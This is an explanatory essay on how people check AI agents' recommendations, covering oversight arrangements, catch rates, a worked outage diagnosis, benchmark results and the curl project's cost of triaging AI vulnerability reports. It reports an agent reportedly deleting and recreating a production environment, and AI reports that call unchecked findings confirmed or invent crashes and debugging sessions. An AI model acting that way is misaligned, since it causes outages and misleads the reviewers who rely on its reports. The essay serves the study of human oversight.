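# Human checks on AI agents' recommendations: what they cost and when they fail

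## What it means to have a person check an AI agent's recommendation

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, uses tools, and reports or acts on what it finds. Engineers use agents to diagnose outages and repair code. Security teams use them to look for vulnerabilities, mathematicians to look for proofs, and laboratory scientists to look for experiments worth running. In all of these fields, a person usually checks what the agent proposes, as a safeguard, before anyone relies on it. The check can range from a glance at a screen to weeks of laboratory work.

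*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage at Google. (SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep services running.) An alert pages Medrano Llamas, and he uses a command-line agent built on Google's Gemini model to investigate. The agent fetches the alert data, looks for correlated changes in the monitoring data, scans the logs and recommends restarting the failing job. He reads the plan, thinks it "looks solid" and tells the agent to go ahead.

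The restart fails. The agent finds that this job is the only one failing in its cluster, which suggests a problem in the job's own code or configuration. Medrano Llamas directs it to the relevant source folder, and in under two minutes it traces the outage to a logic error in a recent configuration push. At his request, it drafts a change that reverts the bad configuration and adds a safeguard. It leaves the change for him to review and approve, and this time the service recovers.

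### Approval and verification

Everything the agent asked the engineer to accept was a recommendation, a word that covers explanations, findings, fixes and actions. The restart was a recommended action, and the configuration error was a recommended explanation that came with a fix. An agent often considers several explanations at once. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name at Meta that investigates outages by keeping a list of competing hypotheses and marking each one supported, refuted or unresolved. The hypotheses on such a list are candidates until someone checks them.

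Verification means gathering evidence on whether a recommendation is right. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reserve the word "verifiable" for results that people can check with evidence from outside the model's own narrative. An engineer who reads an agent's plan and finds it sensible learns that it is coherent, but a wrong plan can be coherent too. In the Google case, checking whether neighbouring jobs were also failing would have counted as verification and would probably have cast doubt on the restart beforehand.

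Approval means letting a recommendation take effect, with or without verification. Medrano Llamas approved the restart, and the account mentions no evidence he gathered first. This may well have been sensible, because Google's on-call engineers try to stop the damage to users before they know its cause, and they can quickly tell if a restart has failed. Approving without verification causes trouble when a wrong recommendation appears to work. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment service whose new release never clears its cache. Memory fills up, payments slow down, and retries from the checkout page add to the load. Restarting part of the service may reduce the delays for a while without fixing the fault, whereas rolling back the release removes it. An engineer who approves the restart and sees the delays shrink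 could easily conclude that the diagnosis was right.

In the extreme case, a human check adds nothing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats a decision as in effect automated when the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, even if the operator's name is on the record.

### Where the person stands

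Organisations place the person at different points in the agent's work, and the placement limits what even a perfect reviewer could stop.

With approval before each action, the agent prepares a step and waits for a person to accept it. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent called AI Operator that works this way for critical operations. It investigates and selects a remedy, and an engineer must accept the remedy before anything changes. Only this arrangement has a person check every harmful step before it happens, including steps that nobody can undo, but it depends on every step reaching that person.

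An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows how a human check can fail, although the parties dispute what happened. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let a coding agent named Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder quotes an Amazon employee who said of two recent outages that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon rejects this account, describing a brief interruption to one cost-reporting service in one region and blaming misconfigured access controls, which it calls user error. The company also told reporters that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In both accounts, the default request for authorization did not prevent the outage, so the protection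 an approval step gives depends on the permissions around it.

Review of finished work comes later, after the agent has handed over a patch, a report or a manuscript. A person examines it before anyone merges or publishes it. This reviewer can keep a bad result from spreading, but cannot undo what the agent did along the way, such as deleting a file or sending out private data. The reviewer also depends on what the agent's makers release. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83 percent came with released code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or traces (records of the steps the agent took) needed to reproduce a run. For at least 11 of the 24, an outside reviewer can read the code but lacks the seeds or traces needed to reproduce the run behind the claimed result.

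In a spot check, a person reviews only a sample of an agent's outputs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's engineers manually review a varied selection of incidents to build a set of expert-verified answers, which they use to calibrate the automatic scoring of their agents. Reviewing a sample can show how often an agent errs and whether it should have more freedom, but it does very little to stop any particular error. A team that checks a random 5 percent of outputs and judges each one correctly will find about 5 percent of the mistakes, and it has a 95 percent chance of missing any given disastrous action.

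Under referral of exceptions, the agent handles routine cases alone and sends the rest to a person. AI Operator already deals with minor incidents without approval, and it calls in an engineer when it cannot identify the cause or when the case falls outside its permitted boundaries. This saves the most human time of the four arrangements (apart, perhaps, from very thin sampling), but no person sees the cases that the agent treats as routine and gets wrong. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among the flawed assumptions about oversight, and notes that even a system that detects its own uncertainty may have no mechanism for deferring to anyone. Google's design partly addresses this with a separate control program that assesses each proposed action and sends it to an engineer if the risk score is elevated or the state of the system looks abnormal, however confident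 the agent is. That should catch many dangerous actions, but a harmless-looking action based on a wrong diagnosis would presumably still go through.

Organisations can combine these arrangements. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting the work so that an operator watches single outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. In published research on running online services, people still hold most of the authority. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classed 14 as copilots, which advise while a person carries out every action. Six more could investigate on their own but not change anything, and two could alter a running service within narrow limits.

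### The four outcomes of a check

A check can end in four ways, because the recommendation is either right or wrong and the person either accepts or rejects it. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from background noise. In oversight, the signal is evidence that the system has gone wrong. This approach distinguishes missing a fault from raising a false alarm, two mistakes that are ordinarily both called "errors".

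The numbers below are invented. An agent makes 200 recommendations, and one reviewer rules on all of them.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Recommendation is wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of recommendations that are right (or wrong) before anyone checks them. Here, 120 of 200 are right, or 60 percent. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the check stops, 60 of 80, or 75 percent. The false pass rate is the share of wrong recommendations that get through, 20 of 80, or 25 percent. Precision is the share of accepted recommendations that are right, 108 of 128, or about 84 percent.

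The check raised the share of right answers from 60 percent to 84 percent, but the engineer also rejected 12 good recommendations. During an outage, each of those rejections adds minutes of downtime while the engineer looks for another fix.

Precision is the easiest of these figures to misread because it depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. Suppose a better agent is right 90 percent of the time, and a new reviewer approves everything without reading it. Precision is then 90 percent, higher than the careful reviewer achieved with the earlier agent, even though the catch rate is zero. If the careful reviewer takes over and works as before, precision rises to about 97 percent. But this reviewer now rejects 18 right recommendations and only 15 wrong ones, so more than half of the objections are mistaken, and the reviewer might reasonably begin to object less.

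Real base rates can be well below 90 percent. Ghosh and colleagues report that Diviner identified the exact cause of an outage in 45 percent of the cases they could score, and gave a useful direction in 60 percent. An engineer who took every diagnosis as the exact cause would have been wrong more often than right. The two figures also show that the table's first column depends on what counts as right. "The fault lies somewhere in the network" may be right enough for choosing where to look next but far too vague for choosing a repair, so whoever measures a check has to define that beforehand.

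The catch rate is hard to measure because someone has to establish separately which recommendations were wrong. Google's command-line tool logs what the agent proposed and what the person approved. A log like that provides the bottom row of the table (128 accepted, 72 rejected) but not the rows above, because a wrong recommendation looks the same as a right one when it is approved. Errors are easier to find in outages, where a bad fix often fails visibly. A wrong explanation that nobody acts on, or a false finding in a long report, can go undetected permanently and still be counted as accepted.

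### Why people are in the loop at all

One reason to have a person check an agent's recommendation is that people know things the agent does not. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas mention that rolling back a program is generally safe, but may not be while the service is receiving a configuration push. An agent connected to the right records could learn of the push, but much of the relevant knowledge is harder to get. Ghosh and colleagues stress that the expertise needed to explain an outage is spread among the owners of many different services. A person who has the missing knowledge and thinks to apply it improves the decision.

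Another purpose of a human check is to assign responsibility. Google's tool makes the engineer confirm each change partly so that a human remains accountable for it, and some laws now require human oversight of high-risk systems. But a signature assigns responsibility whether or not the signer looked at anything. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

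The third reason to have a person check is that they can stop an irreversible action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents need supervision while they run, because their mistakes can be harmful or permanent and no test before release can cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, likewise see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. Google gives its engineers a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress, and requires tools to offer a dry run, which predicts an action's effects before anything changes. Such controls are very important once someone has noticed a problem, but they do not help anyone notice it. Zhu and Cai caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

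Two of these reasons, the missing knowledge and the power to stop harm, depend on the person recognising a bad recommendation. Organisations that add an approval step often assume that the person will, and so treat a claim as verified once someone has approved it. In the terms of the table, they assume that the catch rate stays high when the reviewer is an ordinary employee with limited time and other work to do. Mitchell and colleagues deny that having an overseer guarantees reliable oversight. The doubt goes back at least to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people monitoring machines installed to outperform them. Whether the catch rate stays high is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a restart, a security report and a proof.

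## How to check one proposed explanation

Checking an explanation means looking for something that would be different if the explanation were wrong. The full check has seven steps: restate the explanation as a prediction, confirm the facts it cites, reproduce the effect, run a test that distinguishes it from other explanations, look at evidence the agent did not select, test the fix, and record the result. Few incidents need all seven. During an outage, an engineer will often apply a reversible fix first and do the rest once the service is back.

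In this invented example, engineers at a website that sells concert tickets release a new version of the booking service at 14:00 on a Friday. At 14:04 bookings begin to time out, and soon 30 percent of them fail. An agent investigates and blames the release. It reports that the new version changed the code that opens database connections, that the logs are full of connection timeouts, and that the trouble began four minutes after the release. It dismisses a surge in traffic as the cause because total requests rose by only 3 percent. It recommends rolling back the release.

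The true cause is a change in the kind of traffic. Also at 14:00, a partner site began selling group tickets, and a group booking holds a database connection about 40 times as long as an ordinary booking does. The extra 3 percent of requests therefore more than doubled the demand for connections, and the database ran out of them.

### Prediction, facts and reproduction

An explanation is easier to test when the reviewer restates it as a prediction. For example, "the release caused the outage" becomes "the old version would have handled the requests that arrived after 14:00", which an engineer can check. Some explanations are too vague to restate this way. If an agent reports that a release "put the system under stress", no result would count against that explanation, and the reviewer should ask for a more specific one. The reviewer can skip the restatement for a quick restart of one server,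 but then risks reading whatever happens next as confirmation.

The reviewer then opens the logs, the graphs and the release record to check that the cited facts exist and mean what the agent thinks they mean. They often don't. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with five different language models on 335 recorded failures. It misread the data in 71 percent of the 1,675 runs and got the timing wrong in 23 percent, mainly by confusing time zones. An agent can also misinterpret a genuine result. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe agents that test a connection on the wrong port and treat the resulting failure as a symptom of the outage. So the reviewer should rerun the agent's most important query and read the query as well as the result.

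When time is short, it is reasonable to check only the facts on which the conclusion depends. Someone who checks none of them may act on a log line that never existed. In the ticket example, all the facts are correct: the code did change, the timeouts are real, and the times are right. But they would also be true if the partner's sale were the cause.

To reproduce the effect, an engineer sets up a copy of the booking service with its own database and replays the requests recorded after 14:00. The new version times out, as it did in production. The replay combined the new code with the new traffic, and either could be responsible, so the timeout doesn't prove the explanation. If the replay had run smoothly, the explanation or the copy would have been missing something important. Engineers can skip this step while the fault is still visible in production, or if they have no realistic copy,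 but then they can't run the next test without risk to customers.

### A test that separates the rivals

The engineer now replays the same requests against the old version. It times out too, so the prediction was wrong, and the outage would have happened without the release. The new version handles that morning's requests without errors, so the release was not enough to cause the outage by itself. These two runs also rule out a third possibility, that the outage needed both the new code and the new traffic, because neither run would have failed in that case.

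If a few live servers still ran the old version, comparing them with the rest would be quicker. But equal failure rates wouldn't show that the new release didn't cause the failures, even though that is true here. All the servers share one database, so if the new version had been holding too many connections, the old servers would have failed as well.

| What the engineer observes | Expected if the release is the cause? | Expected if the traffic is the cause? |
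|---|---|---|
| Errors begin just after 14:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Logs show connection timeouts | Yes | Yes |
| The new version fails on the afternoon's requests, in a copy | Yes | Yes |
| Live servers on the old version fail too | Yes, through the shared database | Yes |
| Errors fall after a rollback | Yes | Yes, for a while |
| The old version fails on the afternoon's requests, in a copy | No | Yes |

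Only the last row separates the two explanations. The first five could all appear in a long, convincing report that the release was to blame. A reviewer with time for only one step should usually choose the test in the last row. Tests of this kind can also shorten a longer list of candidate explanations. A reviewer who skips it can still approve a reversible fix, but should not describe the explanation as verified.

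The replay rules out the release as the cause of the outage but doesn't identify the actual cause. To find it, the reviewer needs evidence the agent did not select, in particular a measurement that changed when the failure began and that the report leaves out. The agent looked at total requests. Breaking them down by type and sender shows that group bookings from one partner rose from almost none to about 3 percent of the total at 14:00. Agents commonly leave gaps like this. Kim and colleagues found that the agent skipped a relevant component or measurement in 64 percent of runs and relied on a single type of monitoring data in 27 percent. Skipping this search is tolerable when the incident closely matches a familiar pattern. In other cases, a reviewer who skips it is judging the agent's conclusion on evidence the agent gathered while pursuing it.

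### Testing the fix and recording the check

Applying a fix also tests the explanation behind it, though often weakly. Suppose the engineers take the agent's advice and roll back at 14:30. The rollback restarts every server, which releases the stuck connections, and errors fall for ten minutes. If the partner sells out of group tickets in that time, the errors don't return, so the team blames the release and closes the incident. The partner's next sale then causes another outage.

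In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about reliability work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Palcuie advises engineers to roll back if that is easy and then see whether the errors go down. This is good advice for restoring service, but it is less useful for finding the cause. A stronger test in the ticket example would be to limit group bookings while leaving the new version in place. If the errors stop, and return when the engineers briefly lift the limit, that supports the traffic explanation, because the errors would probably have continued under the limit if the release were the cause. Where a second round of errors would hurt customers, engineers can lift the limit in the copy instead. Engineers in a hurry can cut other parts of this step, but they should still test a fix in a copy first if it can't be undone, as with deleting data.

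The record should contain the prediction, the tests and their results, the rival explanations that nobody tested, and the name of whoever approved the fix. One line is enough for a trivial incident. Without a record, later readers can't tell whether someone tested the explanation or merely accepted it, and writing "confirmed" without naming a test is hardly better. Palcuie describes one way to keep that difference visible. Anthropic's reliability engineers have Claude draft the incident report and insert a to-do for a human wherever it is unsure, and the report becomes official only after people have resolved every to-do. This catches only the doubts that Claude flags, so Palcuie also urges engineers to review such a draft before sharing it.

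### How well agents diagnose incidents

How much of this procedure is worth doing depends partly on how often the agent is right. The best-known test of this is OpenRCA, the set of 335 failures that Kim and colleagues used. The failures come from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. For each one, the agent has to use monitoring data to work out which component failed, why, and when. The best of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.5 percent of cases fully right, and the worst got 3.9 percent. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, ran OpenRCA's standard agent with the newer GPT-5.2 and got between 11 and 29 percent, depending on the system.

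Knowledge of the particular system helps a lot. Gopal and Krishnan extracted rules from already diagnosed failures in one deployment of the online market. When they gave those rules to their own agent, its score on a second deployment rose from 14 to 36 percent.

Agents do much better on some other tests. For Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues introduced faults into two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and recorded each system's state so that every agent could investigate the same 754 cases. They gave the agents a list of possible components and fault types. The best of 11 models named the component and fault type correctly in 78 percent of the shop cases. GPT-5 did best on the train service, with 68 percent, but solved none of its hardest cases, in which performance suffers although every component can appear healthy. Martini (2025) reports in *Beyond AI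 in the Wild* that a team of cooperating agents located 82 percent of faults, but the test covered only 17 scenarios, and locating a fault is often easier than identifying it.

These figures run from 4 to 82 percent, largely because the tests differ in what they require and how much help they give the agent. Many of the models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. I would not use any of these figures as the base rate for a real service, which a team would have to measure for itself.

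An agent may reach a correct diagnosis without enough evidence to support it. For each case, Wang and colleagues identified the observations that would establish the cause and checked whether the agent had made them. On the shop, GPT-5 reached the right answer without that evidence in 33 percent of all cases, which is nearly half of the cases it got right. In one benchmark case, an agent correctly blamed a slowdown on a delay in a service's code. It had seen response times climb from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but it never opened the code, which contained an explicit three-second pause. The researchers reviewed 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to a source, and in 22 its evidence could not rule out other faults.

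*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness by labelling the whole path from fault to symptom, instead of only the root cause as the original benchmark did. *DataTrace* (2026), a paper on faults in data pipelines, reports that OpenRCA 2.0 also showed that a large share of correct answers had no proper grounding.

An explanation is more likely to be right when the agent has gathered all the evidence, so this is useful for a reviewer to check. The shop figures imply that GPT-5 was right about 90 percent of the time when it had the full evidence, and only about 54 percent of the time when it did not. Complete evidence is a less reliable sign with a weaker model. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, was right only about 61 percent of the time when it had all the evidence, because it often misinterpreted what it had found.

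Reports from production are more favourable, though most concern easy cases or single incidents. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, published one team's account of using a diagnostic agent called HolmesGPT. About 40 percent of investigations resolve on their own, all of them cases where the cause is obvious and the alert matches a runbook (written instructions for a known problem). When the team tested one model on a single alert, removing the runbooks lowered its score from 4.6 to 3.6 out of 5. Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* describes an outage in which the company's assistant found the cause in eight minutes, 20 minutes before the on-call engineers. This was one incident, chosen by the company that sells the assistant. For *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, Palacin and Brown (2025) introduced faults themselves, tested several models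 on them, and concluded that autonomous diagnosis "is not there yet".

### Correlation mistaken for cause

Palcuie describes a diagnosis that Claude repeatedly got wrong. When Claude answers a user, its servers keep intermediate results in a cache so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. The cache is fragile, and when it fails, the servers have to reprocess a lot of text, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling at the moment errors appear. The real problem is the lost cache, but when asked what happened, Claude says that request volume increased, that this is a capacity problem, and that the team should add servers.

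Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Adding the case to Claude's standing instructions helps with this failure, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others. Palcuie also expects that a new member of the team would immediately accept the capacity explanation. It is plausible because the doubling is real and the graph fits, and adding servers might even reduce the errors for a time. A reviewer needs to check the state of the cache, but would have to know that the cache can fail in this way to think of checking it.

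The agent wrongly dismissed traffic in the ticket example and wrongly blamed it in Palcuie's. In both, two things changed together and the agent took one to be the cause of the trouble. Timing is still a good source of leads. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a night when about 44 tests were not running on a new service. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch for a piece of code) that morning. An engineer can test a lead like that by turning the flag off.

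A change that came after the problem began can be ruled out as its cause, but the earliest abnormality isn't necessarily the cause. Gopal and Krishnan instructed their agent to prefer whichever abnormality started first. When they deleted only that instruction, the agent solved 19 of 78 cases instead of 11. They suspect that the earliest abnormal readings were often left over from a previous fault. This was a single run on one system, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

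Engineers still benefit from an agent's help with diagnosis. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors that he would have passed on as an ordinary bug. Claude found that about 200 accounts were all sending requests with exactly 22 images, found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and identified the activity as fraud. Palcuie calls Claude superhuman at gathering observations but does not trust its interpretation of them. ClickHouse's *AI SRE agents* similarly rates agents as strong at collecting evidence and weak at diagnosing new kinds of failure.

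### Why the reviewer has to supply the rivals

ClickHouse attributes the weakness to models locking onto one line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues saw some agents inspect one abnormal component, settle on a plausible cause and stop before checking any other. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same habit in about 3,000 diagnostic runs by six open models, using another model to label the faults in their reasoning. Fixing on one hypothesis too early was among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Runs that showed it were at least 45 percent less likely to be correct than the others. The study can't establish that the fixation caused the errors, since hard cases may produce both.

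An agent chooses each query based on what it already suspects. Once the agent in the ticket example suspected the release, it sensibly read the changed code and searched the logs for connection errors, and both turned up something. Neither step would lead it to count group bookings. By the end, it had plenty of evidence on the release and one misleading number on traffic. The rival explanation looked weak because the agent had barely investigated it, but a reader of the report could not tell that this was the reason.

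Asking an agent again may not help much. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hypothesize-Then-Verify* that agents tend to converge on similar reasoning, even when several of them vote or the same one tries repeatedly. Their system lists a broad range of possible causes and then has to examine each one. Its first choice was right in 61 percent of cases, compared with 22 and 34 percent for two earlier systems. But it also used different models and specially trained checkers, so the forced examination may account for only part of the gain. Kim and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, instructing an agent to state explicit hypotheses for each kind of measurement. The agent searched more widely but still misread what it found.

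So an agent can help add rival explanations, but a reviewer who relies on it for the whole list will probably miss what it misses. A good place to start is everything else that changed at about the same time. Palcuie's colleagues keep a curated record of major changes across the company for this purpose. Claude can search it quickly, but Palcuie then has to stop it from declaring the first suspicious change the root cause. A record like that would not have included the partner's ticket sale, which happened outside the company. To find outside causes like this, the reviewer has to ask who uses the service and what they were doing.

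A reviewer can ask whether a fault elsewhere caused the error that a component reports. On the train service, agents often blamed the application that logged a database error when the fault lay in the database it shared with others. The reviewer should also ask whether the supposed cause could be an effect, as the doubled requests were at Anthropic, and whether more than one thing had to go wrong. Palcuie complains that Claude jumps to a single root cause in its incident reports when there are nearly always several contributing factors, some of them in the system's history, which Claude does not know.

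There will always be more rival explanations than anyone can test, so the ones to test first are those that would change what the team does next. Here, the fix would be a rollback if the release caused the problem, but a limit on a partner's traffic if the group bookings did, so the replay against the old version is worth running before anyone closes the incident. If the fix were the same for both, the team could find out later which was the cause.

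## What a check costs in time and money

Replaying an afternoon's traffic against an old version of a program, as the engineers did in the ticket example, could take a skilled person an hour or two. That is a modest price for one test. The total grows when an agent is often wrong, because people spend time on the wrong candidates as well as the right ones. The basic formula is:

cost per confirmed finding = cost per check ÷ precision

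Precision here means the share of reported candidates that are right, since nobody has accepted any of them yet. If a check takes two hours and one candidate in ten is right, a reviewer needs ten checks, or 20 hours, on average to confirm one. Halving the time per check or doubling the precision would cut that to 10 hours.

The formula assumes that someone checks every candidate, that right and wrong candidates take equally long to check, and that the reviewer never rejects a right one. Real reviewers sometimes do, and if they reject a share r of the right candidates, the cost per confirmed finding becomes the cost per check ÷ (precision × (1 − r)). In the invented example of 200 recommendations, the careful reviewer rejected 12 of the 120 right ones, or 10 percent, which raises the cost per confirmed finding by about 11 percent. Losing those 12 recommendations would often matter more than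 the extra time.

### The curl project's record

The curl project has published an unusually full record of these costs. Its free program and code library transfer data over the internet on phones, cars, televisions and servers. From 2019, curl paid outsiders a bounty for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them by July 2025, or roughly $1,100 each.

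By then the reports had become much worse. Only about 5 percent of those received in 2025 had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed about 20 percent as AI slop, and others were just as bad without any obvious sign of AI. Three or four of the seven people on the security team reviewed each report, spending 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report and, at 5 percent precision, 30 to 240 person-hours per vulnerability. The upper figure assumes that every report took as long as the slowest, so the true figure was probably much nearer the lower one. But even 30 person-hours cost more than the average bounty at any wage above $37 an hour. Some of Stenberg's colleagues may have only three hours a week for curl, and one bad report could use up all three.

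In the October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg showed one such report. It listed a nonexistent function as the cause and included a made-up debugging session and a crash that never happens.

The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026. It also moved its vulnerability reports from HackerOne, a commercial reporting platform, to GitHub, where its developers work on the code. Stenberg admitted in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move was a mistake, and the project returned the reports to HackerOne from March 1, still without a reward.

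After that, the poor reports almost stopped. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16 percent, about what it had been before the AI-written reports, and more of the other reports described real bugs. Almost all reports now involved AI. The end of curl's bounty can't be the whole explanation, because developers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The AI tools were also improving at the time.

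The number of reports rose along with their quality. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that more than one report a day was arriving, twice the rate of 2025. If each check still took as long as in 2025, the team would now spend 10 to 80 person-hours on checks for each vulnerability it found, a third of the earlier figure. But checking seven reports a week would take 10 to 84 person-hours, more than three times the 3 to 24 needed for two a week. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on the list, and his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his hours.

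Also in May, curl received the results of a scan with Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", although nobody at curl had yet looked at them. The security team spent several hours on the five and kept one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in collaboration with OpenAI and produced 22 issues. Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, reported that the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

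In October 2026, about ten new reports a day arrived over one weekend and the days that followed. Sorting them out took Stenberg most of the week, according to *Daniel's week* of October 24. On October 26, the team began asking people to report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledged that this would not reduce the work per report, but hoped to share it among more people.

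### The 45 findings of November 2026

The team had meanwhile signed up for OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On November 5 they received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities in curl, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Each came with a report and a reproducer (a small program or set of steps that triggers the fault), and many also had a suggested patch. Stenberg entered them on GitHub, partly by script and partly by hand, and spread the work over several days to avoid overloading his colleagues.

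Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five of the 45 to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last one recommended replacing curl's correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, and applying that patch unchecked would have cost far more than checking it.

The team confirmed five vulnerabilities among 45 findings, a precision of 11 percent, or nine checks per vulnerability. Stenberg does not say how long the checks took. If three people each spent an hour on every finding, which is within the range he gave in 2025, the batch would have taken 135 person-hours, or 27 per vulnerability. But 41 of the 45 findings described a real problem of some kind. Counting all of those, precision was 91 percent and the same hours come to 3.3 per problem. Which figures matter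 depends on whether curl wanted only vulnerabilities or bugs of any kind.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Checks per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, first half of 2025 | About 5% | 20 |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| All reports, spring 2026 | 15–16% | 6 to 7 |
| Trail of Bits week, June 2026 | 1 of 22 by June 12 | 22 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 5 of 45 | 9 |

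The rows are not a ranking of the tools. By November the team had raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability, so some findings it classed as bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities in the spring. Results from small batches also vary a great deal. *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 mentions eight new reports in one week, none of which the team confirmed, and the formula gives no result for a week like that. A team that wants to know its own costs should add up its figures over several months.

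### Why better reports take longer

In the October talk, Stenberg said that assessing a report takes "hours to days per issue" and that better reports take more time. The range probably includes waiting for colleagues and for the person who sent the report. Stenberg (2025) had already written in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessments took from hours to several days and usually involved several team members.

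A reviewer can dismiss an invented report after finding that the function it cites doesn't exist. If the report is accurate, the code is as described and the reproducer works, so the reviewer has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the fault, which is harder. Many recent findings depend on strange combinations of curl's options that no application is likely to use. Others describe a failure that happens every time, so a developer would notice it at once. Ruling these out requires knowing how people use curl. Stenberg thinks AI is still weak at judging when a bug is a vulnerability, though he says human reporters are too.

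The reports are also long. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) describes them as accurate but convoluted and often repetitive, with hundreds of lines each. He would like them to start with a short paragraph written by a person. Several people may also run similar tools on the same code, so the team has to recognise when differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

Confirming a vulnerability leads to more work, which the formula leaves out. Someone has to write or correct the patch, find out which version introduced the fault, and explain it in a public advisory. The patch usually takes little time once the team understands the problem.

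### Costs that the formula leaves out

A queue of unchecked findings causes delay. Eleven of the bugs from the November batch were still open on the 18th. OSS-Scanner reported 25 more findings in early December, and the team put them all off until after its next release, as Stenberg explained in *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026. The scanner rated all 25 low in severity, so a short wait probably did little harm. Waiting is more dangerous when the queue may contain a serious flaw, because attackers can find it with the same tools. Quick triage limits that danger, and Stenberg estimates that the team could quickly place over 90 percent of recent years' submissions below high severity.

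Checking also takes time from other work, and a count of hours per report leaves out that lost work. The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, and within days its members were reviewing proposed features and improving the documentation again. *Daniel's week* of November 14, 2026 listed finding time to develop curl at all among the project's challenges.

True but trivial findings also create work, because a reviewer can't simply throw them out. When the curl project confirms a vulnerability, the vulnerability gets a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue, and everyone who distributes or relies on curl may then have to respond. Stenberg and his colleagues considered dismissing all low-severity issues, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and if the project refused an entry for a true vulnerability, someone else would issue it. Stenberg now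 intends to turn down more reports on the grounds that the problem does not hurt any actual user.

A stricter standard creates the opposite risk of rejecting an important report. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a curl flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours, rated it high in severity, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A tired reviewer might have dismissed the report as another exaggeration. Dismissing it would have saved a few hours but left the flaw unfixed, and nobody would have recorded a mistake.

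### Reviewing code that agents write

Code review involves a similar imbalance, since an agent can write a change in minutes but a person then has to decide whether to merge it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that has reorganised much of its work around agents. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Engineers' commits (recorded changes to the code) rose fivefold in six months, according to a Fortune article about the report, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If changes increase fivefold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer must review five times as much, give each change a fifth of the time, or leave most of the checking to software.

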